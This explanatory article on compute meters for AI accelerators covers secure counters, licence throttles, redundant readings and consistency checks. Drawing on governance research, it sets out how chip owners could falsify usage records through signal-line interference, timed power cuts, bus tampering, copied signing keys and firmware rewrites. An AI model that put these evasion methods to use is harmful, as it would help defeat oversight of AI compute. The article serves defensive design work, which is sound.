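# Tampering with compute meters on AI chips: redundant readings, consistency checks and responses to failed checks

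## What a compute meter is and why someone would falsify it

A compute meter is circuitry that counts or estimates the work an AI chip has done. The idea comes from AI governance, the making and enforcing of rules for AI, because several of those rules depend on how much computation went into a system. A regulator, treaty partner or licence issuer could read the meter instead of relying on the chip owner's word. But the owner has the chip, and with enough time and equipment can interfere with the meter's inputs. The usual proposal for making this harder is to take several readings of the same work, compare them, and impose a penalty if they disagree. Very little of this has been built into chips yet.

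Most AI chips, also called accelerators, are descended from graphics processors (GPUs), and much of the literature uses Nvidia's H100 as its example. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, stores what it has learnt as large grids of numbers. Training and running it both consist mainly of multiplying such grids together, which an accelerator does with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

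The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Multiplying a grid of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns gives *m* × *n* results. Each result takes *k* multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes roughly 2*mkn* FLOP. Training a large model requires a vast number of these products. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a chip that performed 10¹⁵ a second without pause would need more than three centuries to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days, so the total that a regulator cares about is a sum over thousands of meters.

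### What there is to count

A compute meter could measure quantities other than FLOP. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists seven quantities and the kind of work each one tracks. Each quantity's definition determines what it misses.

| Quantity | Work it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | The same work done on integer units |
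| Uses of integer units | Fast matrix multiplication | Floating-point work |
| Bytes moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results, training data | How much arithmetic each byte served |
| Bytes moved between chips | Training or running a model across many chips | Work that stays on one chip |
| Bytes moved over PCIe, the link to the host computer | Saving copies of the model, loading data | Work between transfers |
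| Energy | How heavily the hardware is in use | What the work was |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use | Whether the arithmetic units were busy |

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chooses clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace everything a chip does, as the quantity to meter. Every AI chip can count them, the count closely tracks running time, and a chip probably has several clocks that can be compared. An idle chip also uses up cycles while its clock is running. This hardly matters for Petrie's aim, which is only to switch chips on or off, but it matters a good deal for a rule about training compute. Multiplying cycles by the most FLOP a chip can do per cycle gives only an upper limit on the work done, and the actual amount may be far lower.

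### Counters that the user can reset

Today's accelerators already count most of these things. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, notes that the H100 has on-device counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over both kinds of link, and power. Engineers use these performance counters to find bugs and see why a program runs slowly. Users can control the counters and reset them to zero, which is convenient for this work but makes the readings useless to a regulator as evidence.

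O'Gara and colleagues describe a secure meter, which counts the same sort of quantity but which the user cannot set or reset. Only an allowed event, such as a licence renewal, can do that. The count must also survive the chip being switched off. This is difficult because flash memory keeps its contents without power but is slow to write and wears out, while a count of arithmetic operations changes billions of times a second. They suggest copying the value to flash at intervals, perhaps hourly, and using a capacitor to power one last copy when the power fails. They say research is needed on how to adapt performance counters, prevent resets, and protect the values on their way to other parts of the chip.

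### Two uses for a count that others can trust

One use of a compute meter is reporting to regulators. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer must assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures from the developers. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

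A chip with a secure meter could sign its readings so that others can check where they came from. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, the chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key in a security module and gives the verifier the public key before any measurement starts. The chip signs each reading with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm which chip produced the reading and that nobody has altered it since. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the signed claims of many chips into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a given total of FLOP, without disclosing the underlying figures. However, a signature doesn't show that the count was correct, so if a false count reaches the signing circuit, the chip will produce a false report with a valid signature.

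The other use is offline licensing, in which the chip runs until it has used up a licensed amount of work. This requires a licence, a meter, and a throttle that limits the chip when the allowance is gone. In Petrie's design, the licence is a small file containing the number of clock cycles allowed, the identity of one chip, a serial number, and the regulator's signature. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which lasts about six to twelve days at one to two billion cycles a second.

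When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence with the chip's identity, a serial number higher than any it has used before, a sensible allowance and a genuine signature. It stores the serial number, so that the same file cannot work twice, and adds the allowance to the meter, which counts down as cycles pass. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it finds another valid licence. Ansari describes a milder version from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance. A similar commercial mechanism, Intel On Demand, unlocks features of Intel's processors for customers who buy a licence.

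### Who gains from a low reading

In both uses, the motive is to under-report. A developer slightly over a threshold can report a figure slightly under it and avoid the obligations. A licence holder gets extra running time from every cycle the meter misses. A smuggler gains more, because they would have to lie to the regulator to get any licence at all. If the meter stops counting, the smuggler's remaining allowance never runs out, although in Petrie's design it is lost when the chip loses power. A state that has signed a treaty may have the strongest motive, since O'Gara and colleagues expect that secret evasion could bring significant economic or military advantages.

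Engineers have mostly designed chip security to protect the user's secrets from outsiders, but a compute meter has to resist tampering by the user, who has physical access to the hardware and no time limit.

How many chips the cheat must alter depends on the use. In a training run spread evenly over ten thousand chips, disabling one meter hides only a ten-thousandth of the total. To halve the reported figure, the developer has to blank five thousand meters or make all ten thousand read half. Petrie, writing about licensing, worries most about attacks cheap enough to repeat on thousands of chips, which is the right worry if the fear is a very large training run. But a small buyer under export controls gains from each chip with a disabled meter, and may put up with slow, expensive work on every one.

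### Covert and overt adversaries

O'Gara and colleagues divide attackers into three settings, following an earlier report by Onni Aarne and co-authors. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend a lot and do not mind being discovered. A cloud company under domestic law is probably a minimal adversary, a treaty member that cheats is a covert one, and a state that has left the treaty is an open one.

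The terms for protection also need defining, because people use them loosely. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident hardware leaves traces of interference that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it. Tamper-responsive hardware acts by itself when it detects interference, for instance by erasing its secret keys. "Tamper-proof" would mean that no attacker who matters could succeed, and is best read as an ambition.

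Which of these a meter needs depends on the adversary. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying how chips have been used, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of them undetected. Tamper evidence deters a covert adversary, who has something to lose from discovery. An overt adversary will break the seal and carry on, so enforcing a promise about future use requires an enclosure that can disable the chip before the attacker gets through. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify nuclear material. That seems right for checking reports, provided inspectors actually come, but tamper evidence does little to enforce a licence against someone who no longer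 cares about being caught.

Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors combine these pieces in a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It has two main components. The guarantee processor is a small processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, collects readings and checks them against agreed rules. Ideally, its design is published so that anyone can audit it. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and it could surround a single chip or a whole rack. Its sensors can trigger a response that erases keys or, optionally, permanently disables the chip. The design keeps the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

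### How far along the hardware is

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second lowest of four grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The accompanying estimate is 18 months to four years of development by leading chip firms, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Metering seems to need relatively few extra transistors. One proposal scatters up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would make up less than 1 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. A single enclosed guarantee processor would be easier to harden, but creates a single point of failure. Adapting the existing performance counters is the cheapest option, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for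 debugging.

Petrie was more hopeful in 2024, guessing that a proof of concept in firmware, the low-level code built into a chip, would take three months and a sturdier version six. He also guessed that chips already sold could receive the firmware as an update. Public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features. Petrie conceded that a firmware version would remain open to physical attack, which is what tampering with a meter involves. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype, but it uses high-resolution power measurements instead of counting operations inside the chip. No AI chip on sale is publicly known to have a secure meter, though nobody seems to have surveyed the market systematically.

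The US Congress is considering a bill on a related problem, the smuggling of chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad, but neither would measure how much work a chip had done. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act in March 2026. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill by early December 2026, but it was not yet law.

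*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gave the department up to a year after enactment and allowed several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a periodic visit doesn't have to be a surprise, so an owner could clear away the evidence first. The same objection would apply to a tamper-evident meter.

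The argument over feasibility has also been about tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has since announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. Metering is the harder engineering problem, and Ansari rates software-based location tracking a full grade ahead of it. If this act brings meters into American law, the most likely route may be a lesser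 provision, mentioned in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, that instructs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

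## How interference with signal lines falsifies a usage record

If AI chips get secure meters, a regulator will see only a number that describes the chip's arithmetic. The number passes through sensors, registers, wires and memory before the chip signs it, and a false signal at any of these points can make it wrong. A signal line is any wire or bus, on the chip or its circuit board, that carries a measured event or a reading.

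### From arithmetic to report

In a meter that counts floating-point operations, an arithmetic unit sends a pulse along a line to a counter each time it finishes a batch of multiplications, and the counter adds the size of the batch to a running total. (An energy meter instead has a sensor, which samples the current many times a second and turns each sample into a number.) The total sits in a register, a small, fast store that goes blank when the power fails. At intervals, a bus, which is a shared set of wires, carries a copy to non-volatile memory, such as flash. The bus also carries the total to the module that holds the chip's private key. This module signs the total together with the chip's identity and the period it covers, and the owner sends the signed report to the regulator.

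Interfering with a counter's input line makes the counter miss events. If the line goes dead, the record shows an idle chip, and if one pulse in four is lost, the count rises a quarter too slowly. A false signal from an energy sensor is more likely to scale the value down, so a chip drawing 1,000 watts appears to draw 500.

A single false reset at the register can erase everything the meter has counted so far. Petrie and Aarne list a reset FLOP counter among the threats from physical tampering. Today's users can reset their counters with software alone, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a privileged host, the software in charge of the server, can also forge or suppress them. The paper adds that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

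Further along, a bus can deliver an altered value, an old value or the value from a different chip, and the non-volatile memory can return an out-of-date total after a restart. At the end, the owner can leave out a report. O'Gara and colleagues warn of selective reporting when the auditor doesn't know which chips worked together.

These falsifications differ in how long they last. Suppose a chip has done 100 units of work by noon and 200 by midnight, and its meter keeps a running total.

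| False signal | Where it enters | Midnight reading | Once the interference stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the events after noon go missing | Counter input | 175 | The total stays 25 too low |
| The value halves on its way to the signing module | Bus | 100 | The true total reappears |
| Noon's total arrives again | Bus | 100 | The true total reappears |
| An unused chip's total takes its place | Bus | 0 | The true total reappears |
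| Power fails and the total returns to its 6 p.m. copy | Non-volatile memory | 150 | The total stays 50 too low |

Interference before the register only has to last as long as the work the owner wants to hide, but interference after the register has to continue for as long as anyone reads the meter, because the next unaltered reading would show a sudden jump. This is a good reason to report running totals instead of separate hourly figures, since a false figure for one hour does not affect the next. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping a total of every arithmetic operation the chip has ever performed.

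### When the power fails

The usual proposal for keeping a count through a power cut is a monotonic counter, whose value can rise but never fall. Flash memory can't be written as fast as the count rises, so the saved copy is usually a little out of date, and the owner can cut the power at any moment.

Suppose the meter saves its total once an hour. A chip doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that hour, and a power cut just before the save would remove nearly all of it from the record. If this happened every hour, the stored total would barely increase. O'Gara and colleagues tell designers to expect adversarial timing of this kind. They suggest a capacitor to power one last save, which would prevent these losses if it worked every time. It would need a reliable warning of power failure and enough charge to finish writing, and the owner must not be able to interfere with either.

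They also describe an approach without a capacitor, in which the chip adds a fixed amount to its total whenever it starts. If this amount covers the most work that could have gone unsaved, a power cut can never make the record too low. Instead, the record would overstate the user's work, and the error could be large. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If every interruption had restarted every chip (surely too pessimistic) and the meters had saved hourly, each restart would have added, on average, about half an hour of work that was never done. That makes 233 hours in a run of 1,296, an overcount of 18 per cent, and an honest developer close to a threshold would object to it. Saving every minute would reduce the overcount to 0.3 per cent, which the developer might well accept, but it would require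 sixty times as many writes to memory that wears out.

A chip can record a slowly rising count by burning one tiny fuse per step, which nobody can undo. O'Gara and colleagues think this is practical for counting licence activations but not for counting arithmetic operations. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of security blocks across a chip and considers a similar counter made of antifuses, which a high voltage permanently connects instead of breaking. About 2,000 antifuses in each block would cover daily licences for five years. But Petrie notes that the high voltage comes from outside the block, so an attacker might be able to disable it.

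His main design avoids stored counts. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the user gains nothing by cutting the power. A meter that reports usage can't simply reset to zero in the same way, because that would help a user hide past usage.

Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting FLOP across a cluster starts from zero at each power-on, but it spreads copies of the count to other devices. Each accelerator begins a session with a new identifier and attaches its whole log to any data it sends. The receiving device adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for sessions already listed. A repeated or lowered count from the same session therefore changes nothing. Listing sessions separately also prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result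 back. With a single running total, the first accelerator would add the received 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

This scheme's weakness is data that arrives without a log. A developer could save the results of one session and load them into the next as ordinary training data, which would leave the earlier computation out of the total. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device record a fingerprint of all data without a log, and then require either an auditor's explanation or a delay. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per session and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take about two and a half years.

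### What a signature proves

The signature on a report is a long number that the chip calculates from the report and its own private key. If even one digit of the report changes, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows which chip reported and that nobody has altered the figure since, but the chip can also produce a valid signature for a false count. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about trusted cryptography modules, the small separate components that store keys and produce signatures. Such a module may work perfectly, but nobody can trust its output if its input was corrupt.

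Suppose ten thousand chips each run at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for twelve days. Each does about 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP, and together they do 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly more than the EU threshold. Suppose also that on every chip the count halves between the register and the signing module, as it would if every binary digit shifted one place to the right. Each module receives 5.2 × 10²⁰ and signs it. All ten thousand signatures pass the regulator's check, and the reports add up to 5.2 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold.

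If the developer had halved the figures after signing, every signature would have failed. Taking just 4 per cent off each count, rather than half, would be enough to bring this developer's total below the threshold.

Even proof of which device sent a report depends on the private key staying inside that device. In discussing location checks, O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who copies one chip's key to another chip, which can then answer as the first. They therefore prefer that each chip generate its own keys, so that no copy exists outside it. With meters, an idle chip with a copied key could sign reports for a busy one. Petrie's main security block only checks the licence issuer's signatures, so it has no private key to steal, but a meter that signs its own readings needs one.

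An owner might also resubmit an old report. The regulator can prevent this by sending the chip an unpredictable number (a nonce) to include in the signed text. Petrie uses nonces to stop people reusing licences. Each security block generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a licence issued for that number. He puts the chance of the number matching an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. However, a nonce shows only that the signature is new. If last month's total reaches the signing module again, the chip will sign it with this month's nonce.

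### Lines on the chip and lines on the board

Signing comes too late to protect the count, so the lines before it need their own protection, and what they need depends on where they run. Wires on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits, are microscopic and lie among many layers of other wiring. The board around the die has much larger metal tracks, with joints and connectors that someone can reach without opening the chip.

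Petrie and Aarne expect signals that stay within the chip to be much harder to modify. O'Gara and colleagues agree that smaller features and more layers make a circuit harder to find, although the equipment for examining and altering chips is also getting cheaper. Petrie thinks the features on the most advanced chips are already too fine for most chip-editing equipment. He would also put the security circuits right next to circuits the chip needs to function, so that any attempt to alter one risks breaking the other.

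Three kinds of line on the board matter most for metering. One kind, the power-sensor line, carries measurements of the electricity going into the chip. Petrie and Aarne value power readings because falsifying them takes physical modification. But if the sensor is outside the chip, this modification could be made without touching the accelerator, which would continue to draw full power while the record showed less.

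Management buses connect the board's sensors to a controller that data-centre staff use to manage servers remotely. In some servers the controller is a plug-in module. Petrie and Aarne point out that this module already receives power readings and would be relatively easy to replace with a version containing a guarantee processor. But it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

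Some proposals would collect meter readings in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the rest of the machine and can provide attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running. The environment's data still has to travel to and from memory over the memory bus. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for processing data securely inside memory, treats this bus as untrusted because attackers can probe it and tamper with what it carries. In 2025, academic researchers showed that physical access to the memory bus can defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors and on the Nvidia GPUs that rely on them. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside their products' threat model, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans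 no mitigations.

Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode for the H100 excludes advanced physical attacks from its threat model. That exclusion is defensible for cloud computing, but not for a compute meter, because the most likely attacker has physical possession of the machine.

Encrypting a bus helps if the messages also carry an authentication code, which lets the receiver detect any alteration. These measures can't restore a message that never arrived, and the receiver will accept a repeated message unless each message has its own sequence number. They also don't help if a signal was already false when it reached the encryption circuit.

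Some signal lines run inside the accelerator package, which can contain several dies, including stacks of memory, joined by a thin layer of wiring. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker may take the package apart and reassemble it, exploiting these connections while leaving every die intact. One defence is component pairing, in which the parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

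Moving the meter onto the die removes the external line between the event and the counter. If the signing module is there too, it signs the reading before the reading leaves the chip. The chip still depends on the board for electricity. O'Gara and colleagues ask for research into clocks that stay accurate despite temperature changes or interference with the power supply. If a licence expires on a fixed date, a slow clock would extend it.

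### The interlock

A meter beside the main data path relies on a line that the accelerator doesn't need, so if that line fails, the accelerator keeps working and only the usage record is affected. The flexHEG interlock removes this weakness. Petrie and Aarne describe it as a component on the main data path, through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor reads this traffic. Blocking the signals would therefore stop the work, and altering them would give the accelerator the wrong data. The interlock can also encrypt and authenticate whatever leaves the secure enclosure, so that messages altered outside it would fail a check.

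The computing power needed for encryption depends on which path the interlock guards. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes over NVLink (Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators) and 128 gigabytes over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and compare this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations the chip can do each second. On that basis, encrypting all the memory traffic would take about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, all the NVLink traffic 3 per cent, and all the PCIe traffic 0.5 per cent. Dedicated circuits might reduce these figures. An interlock close to the die can monitor the most traffic, but it has to be very fast and fit into very little space.

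For chips that already exist, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Other companies can make a replacement for it, and some controllers already handle encryption at high speed. But an interlock there can monitor only the traffic that passes through the controller. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the controller, so the interlock would miss those exchanges. The controller could try to read the accelerators' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne accept that a sophisticated attacker might falsify these readings because they pass through several other components.

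Even a well-placed interlock monitors only the movement of data, so it can't count multiplications directly. Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting FLOP assumes that the interlock already has an up-to-date count for its own accelerator from performance counters, the accelerator's code or an estimate based on power. If that count is false, the interlock will still attach it to everything the accelerator sends. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several independent sources, since an attacker would then have to falsify all of them.

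## Redundant readings and what makes them independent

A working chip draws current, moves data and completes operations. If separate meters measure these activities, an owner who wants to hide some of the work has to falsify every reading and make the false figures agree. That is harder than falsifying one figure, and it gives the owner more chances to make a mistake.

Petrie writes that several readings with consistency checks could make tampering "much more complicated", an argument he credits to Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. O'Gara and colleagues make the same argument in a sentence or two, as do Petrie and Aarne. None of them estimates the extra cost or reports an attempt to fool such a meter. Petrie gives redundant meters only medium importance in his licensing design, below firmware verification and protected memory.

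### What the traces have in common

A chip's work leaves more than one trace. Transistors use energy when they switch, so a chip can't do 10¹⁵ operations a second on the power it draws when idle. The numbers it multiplies have to come from memory, and if a model is spread over many chips, results have to travel between them.

The traces a program leaves, such as bytes moved, operations counted and energy used, measure different things. The ratio of bytes moved to operations done changes from one program to the next, and a floating-point counter doesn't record work on integer units at all. An owner may therefore be able to leave the meters alone and change the program so that its work barely shows up in the reading that matters. A second reading helps even if nobody has tampered with the meters, since the integer work would still use energy.

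Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data that a guarantee processor could use. The accelerator's memory would show the state of the work and allow snapshots for auditors. The instructions sent to the accelerator would show what kind of work it was, provided the accelerator carries them out. Network traffic would show how many chips were working together, and performance counters would count operations and memory accesses. Power readings could help identify the type of work and cross-check the other four sources.

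They add that how far a reading can be trusted depends on whether it is measured inside the secure enclosure and how much it relies on parts that are easy to attack or hard to audit. This is a good test for a single reading, but when there are several, it also matters whether the readings rely on the same part.

The sources can also interfere with each other. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode stops other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. A guarantee processor plugged into a spare slot would be unable to read that memory whenever the mode was on, unless Nvidia changed the mode.

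### Copies and common causes

Suppose a chip has three identical operation counters fed by one input line, and a quarter of the pulses are lost before the line splits. After 100 operations, all three counters read 75. Comparing them would reveal a broken counter or a single altered register, but not an error in the signal they share.

If an energy meter and a memory-traffic meter replace two of the counters, the missing pulses affect only one of the three readings. The three readings can still go wrong together if they share some other part. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event makes several supposedly separate things fail.

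| Shared part | How one act falsifies several readings | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | A change to the shared wires alters every value they carry | An authentication code added at each meter |
| Clock | A slow timer lowers every reading that depends on elapsed time | A separate time source for each meter |
| Power supply | One power cut returns every total to its last saved copy | Separate backup power for each meter |
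| Firmware | The code that collects the readings can rewrite them all | A route to the check that avoids the shared code |
| Signing key | Whoever holds the key can sign any set of matching figures | A different key for each meter, in separate modules |

The clock is the least obvious component that meters can share. An energy meter needs a timer because energy is power multiplied by time, and a meter of running hours needs one too. If both use the same timer and it runs 10 per cent slow, both totals will be 10 per cent low and will still agree. A slow timer would not affect a count of completed operations, so comparing that count with the other two totals would reveal the error.

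On today's chips, the firmware is probably the most serious common cause. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small control processors, one of which has full access to the GPU. That processor is a convenient place for monitoring code, but altered code there could rewrite every internal reading and keep the figures consistent. Chips with secure boot accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but Petrie and Aarne warn that disturbing the supply voltage can defeat the signature check on a chip that isn't protected against this. Petrie's ranking therefore makes sense, because redundant meters are of little use until the firmware is secure.

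An attacker can reach a power sensor on the board more easily than a counter on the die, but the GPU's firmware doesn't produce the sensor's signal. The sensor is therefore useful for cross-checking an operation counter, as long as its readings don't pass through the GPU before they are compared.

Even fully independent readings must go to the same circuit to be compared. An attacker who controls the result of that comparison doesn't need to falsify any reading.

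### What falsification costs

The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has published a price for fooling a secure meter. Suppose a method of falsifying one reading costs *D* to develop and *c* to apply to each chip. Falsifying that reading on *N* chips then costs *D* + *cN*. With *D* = $1 million, *c* = $500 and *N* = 10,000, the total is $1 million plus $5 million, or $6 million.

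An attacker needs three different methods to falsify three independent readings. If each method costs the same, the total is 3(*D* + *cN*), or $18 million. If the three readings share one line, a single method falsifies them all and the total is only $6 million, the same as for one reading. In that case, the extra meters make the chip more expensive without raising the cost of the attack.

Real designs would often fall somewhere in between. Suppose all the meters are inside the package, and opening it accounts for $400 of the $500 per chip. The attacker opens each package once and then pays $100 for each of the three readings, for a total of $700 per chip. Including the cost of the three methods, tampering with 10,000 chips comes to $10 million.

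| Arrangement | Developing methods | Work on 10,000 chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Three independent readings | $3 million | $15 million | $18 million |
| Three readings inside one package | $3 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| Three readings that share one line | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |

Even three times the cost may be affordable for the chips' owner. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, so $18 million is only 6 per cent of what the owner has already spent. The main adversary in Petrie's paper on embedded off-switches is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, which could easily afford the $18 million.

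For a small buyer with 100 chips, falsifying one reading costs $1.05 million, or $10,500 per chip. Falsifying three independent readings would cost $31,500 per chip, slightly more than the chip itself. On these figures, redundancy deters a small smuggler much better than a large developer, at least until someone sells the method and many buyers share the development cost.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to make an attacker pay for development more than once. One is to vary the chips' designs, so that a tampering method that works on one design fails on another. With four designs in the fleet, falsifying even a single reading would cost $9 million. The other is to fix known weaknesses in each new generation of accelerators, which they expect every two or three years.

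### The chance of going unnoticed

A covert adversary worries more about discovery than expense. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a covert attacker must stay hidden every time, unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying after failures. Defenders can therefore use several checks, none of which has to catch everything.

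Tampering across a larger fleet is more likely to be noticed, because more readings have to be falsified. Suppose each falsification independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed. If one reading is falsified on each of 10,000 chips, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. With three readings per chip, there are 30,000 falsifications, and the chance falls to about 0.05.

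This calculation assumes that each falsification succeeds or fails independently. But a flaw in the falsification method may well appear on every chip of the same design. In the extreme case, one method falsifies all the readings and works either everywhere or nowhere, so the chance of complete success stays at 0.9999 regardless of the number of chips and readings.

Cankaya notes that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas and would use only methods that had proved reliable. Rehearsal could remove flaws that affect every chip and make accidents rarer. If only one falsification in a million went wrong, there would be a 97% chance that all 30,000 went unnoticed. Cankaya still thinks redundancy helps, because the attacker has to get through every layer at the same time, on every attempt.

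A cheat may not need to alter the whole fleet either. It could take 4 per cent off the total by blanking the meters on 400 chips. With the original figure of 0.9999, the chance of going unnoticed is then 0.96 for one reading per chip and 0.89 for three. Redundancy is much better at exposing large falsifications than small ones, and a developer just over a threshold needs only a small one. All these figures also treat a failed check as discovery, though an owner might blame a single failure on a fault.

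### Detecting a disagreement and settling it

If two readings imply 100 and 75 units of work, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If a third reading also implies 100, the 75 looks wrong. Three readings are enough to outvote one false reading, and outvoting *f* false readings takes 2*f* + 1 readings in total.

Majority voting was designed for accidental faults, which seldom give two sensors the same wrong value. If an attacker falsifies two of three readings to match, the false value wins the vote and the accurate meter appears to be broken. On the illustrative figures, a majority vote costs $12 million to defeat, while a rule that all three readings must agree costs $18 million. Voting does make the system more reliable, because one broken sensor doesn't stop an honest owner's chip. A sensible compromise would let the majority decide whether the chip keeps running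 but report every disagreement to the verifier.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting several guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device. The processors would all run the same instructions, and the device would compare their outputs. With three processors, a vote among them could determine what the device does. The idea comes from lock-step, a technique in safety-critical electronics in which processors run the same program side by side so that a fault in one shows up as a difference in their outputs.

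Using processors from several manufacturers guards against a backdoor hidden by one of them, which lock-step was not meant to do. Petrie and Aarne admit that it might also increase the risk of one compromised processor sabotaging the chip. A majority vote would limit the damage if the compromised processor could only vote.

But three processors fed the same false reading will all reach the same false conclusion. Using processors from several makers protects the calculation, but the readings need separate protection. One possibility is to take a reading from the accelerator's memory stacks. Petrie and Aarne report that memory companies such as Samsung are trying to add small processors to these stacks, and suggest that these processors could check a random sample of the accelerator's work. That reading would come from a different company's chips and measure a different quantity, although the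 stack and the accelerator would still share a package and probably a power supply.

Rival states may disagree about which hardware makers to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip when the adversary is highly capable. The paper proposes a system that needs no processor trusted by both sides.

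Their device sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world, and computes short fingerprints of all the traffic for the verifier. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any processing, gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can then check the fingerprints on its own hardware. Both sides still rely on the splitter, but it is simple enough for either to inspect. The system records traffic rather than counting operations, and it depends on guards to make sure no other link leaves the building. It has not been built yet, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

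### Programs that failed together

Different makers can still make the same mistake. The classic evidence is an experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986). Some engineers at the time hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The predicted gains depended on the versions failing independently.

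Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. They ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 130 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working separately made similar mistakes there.

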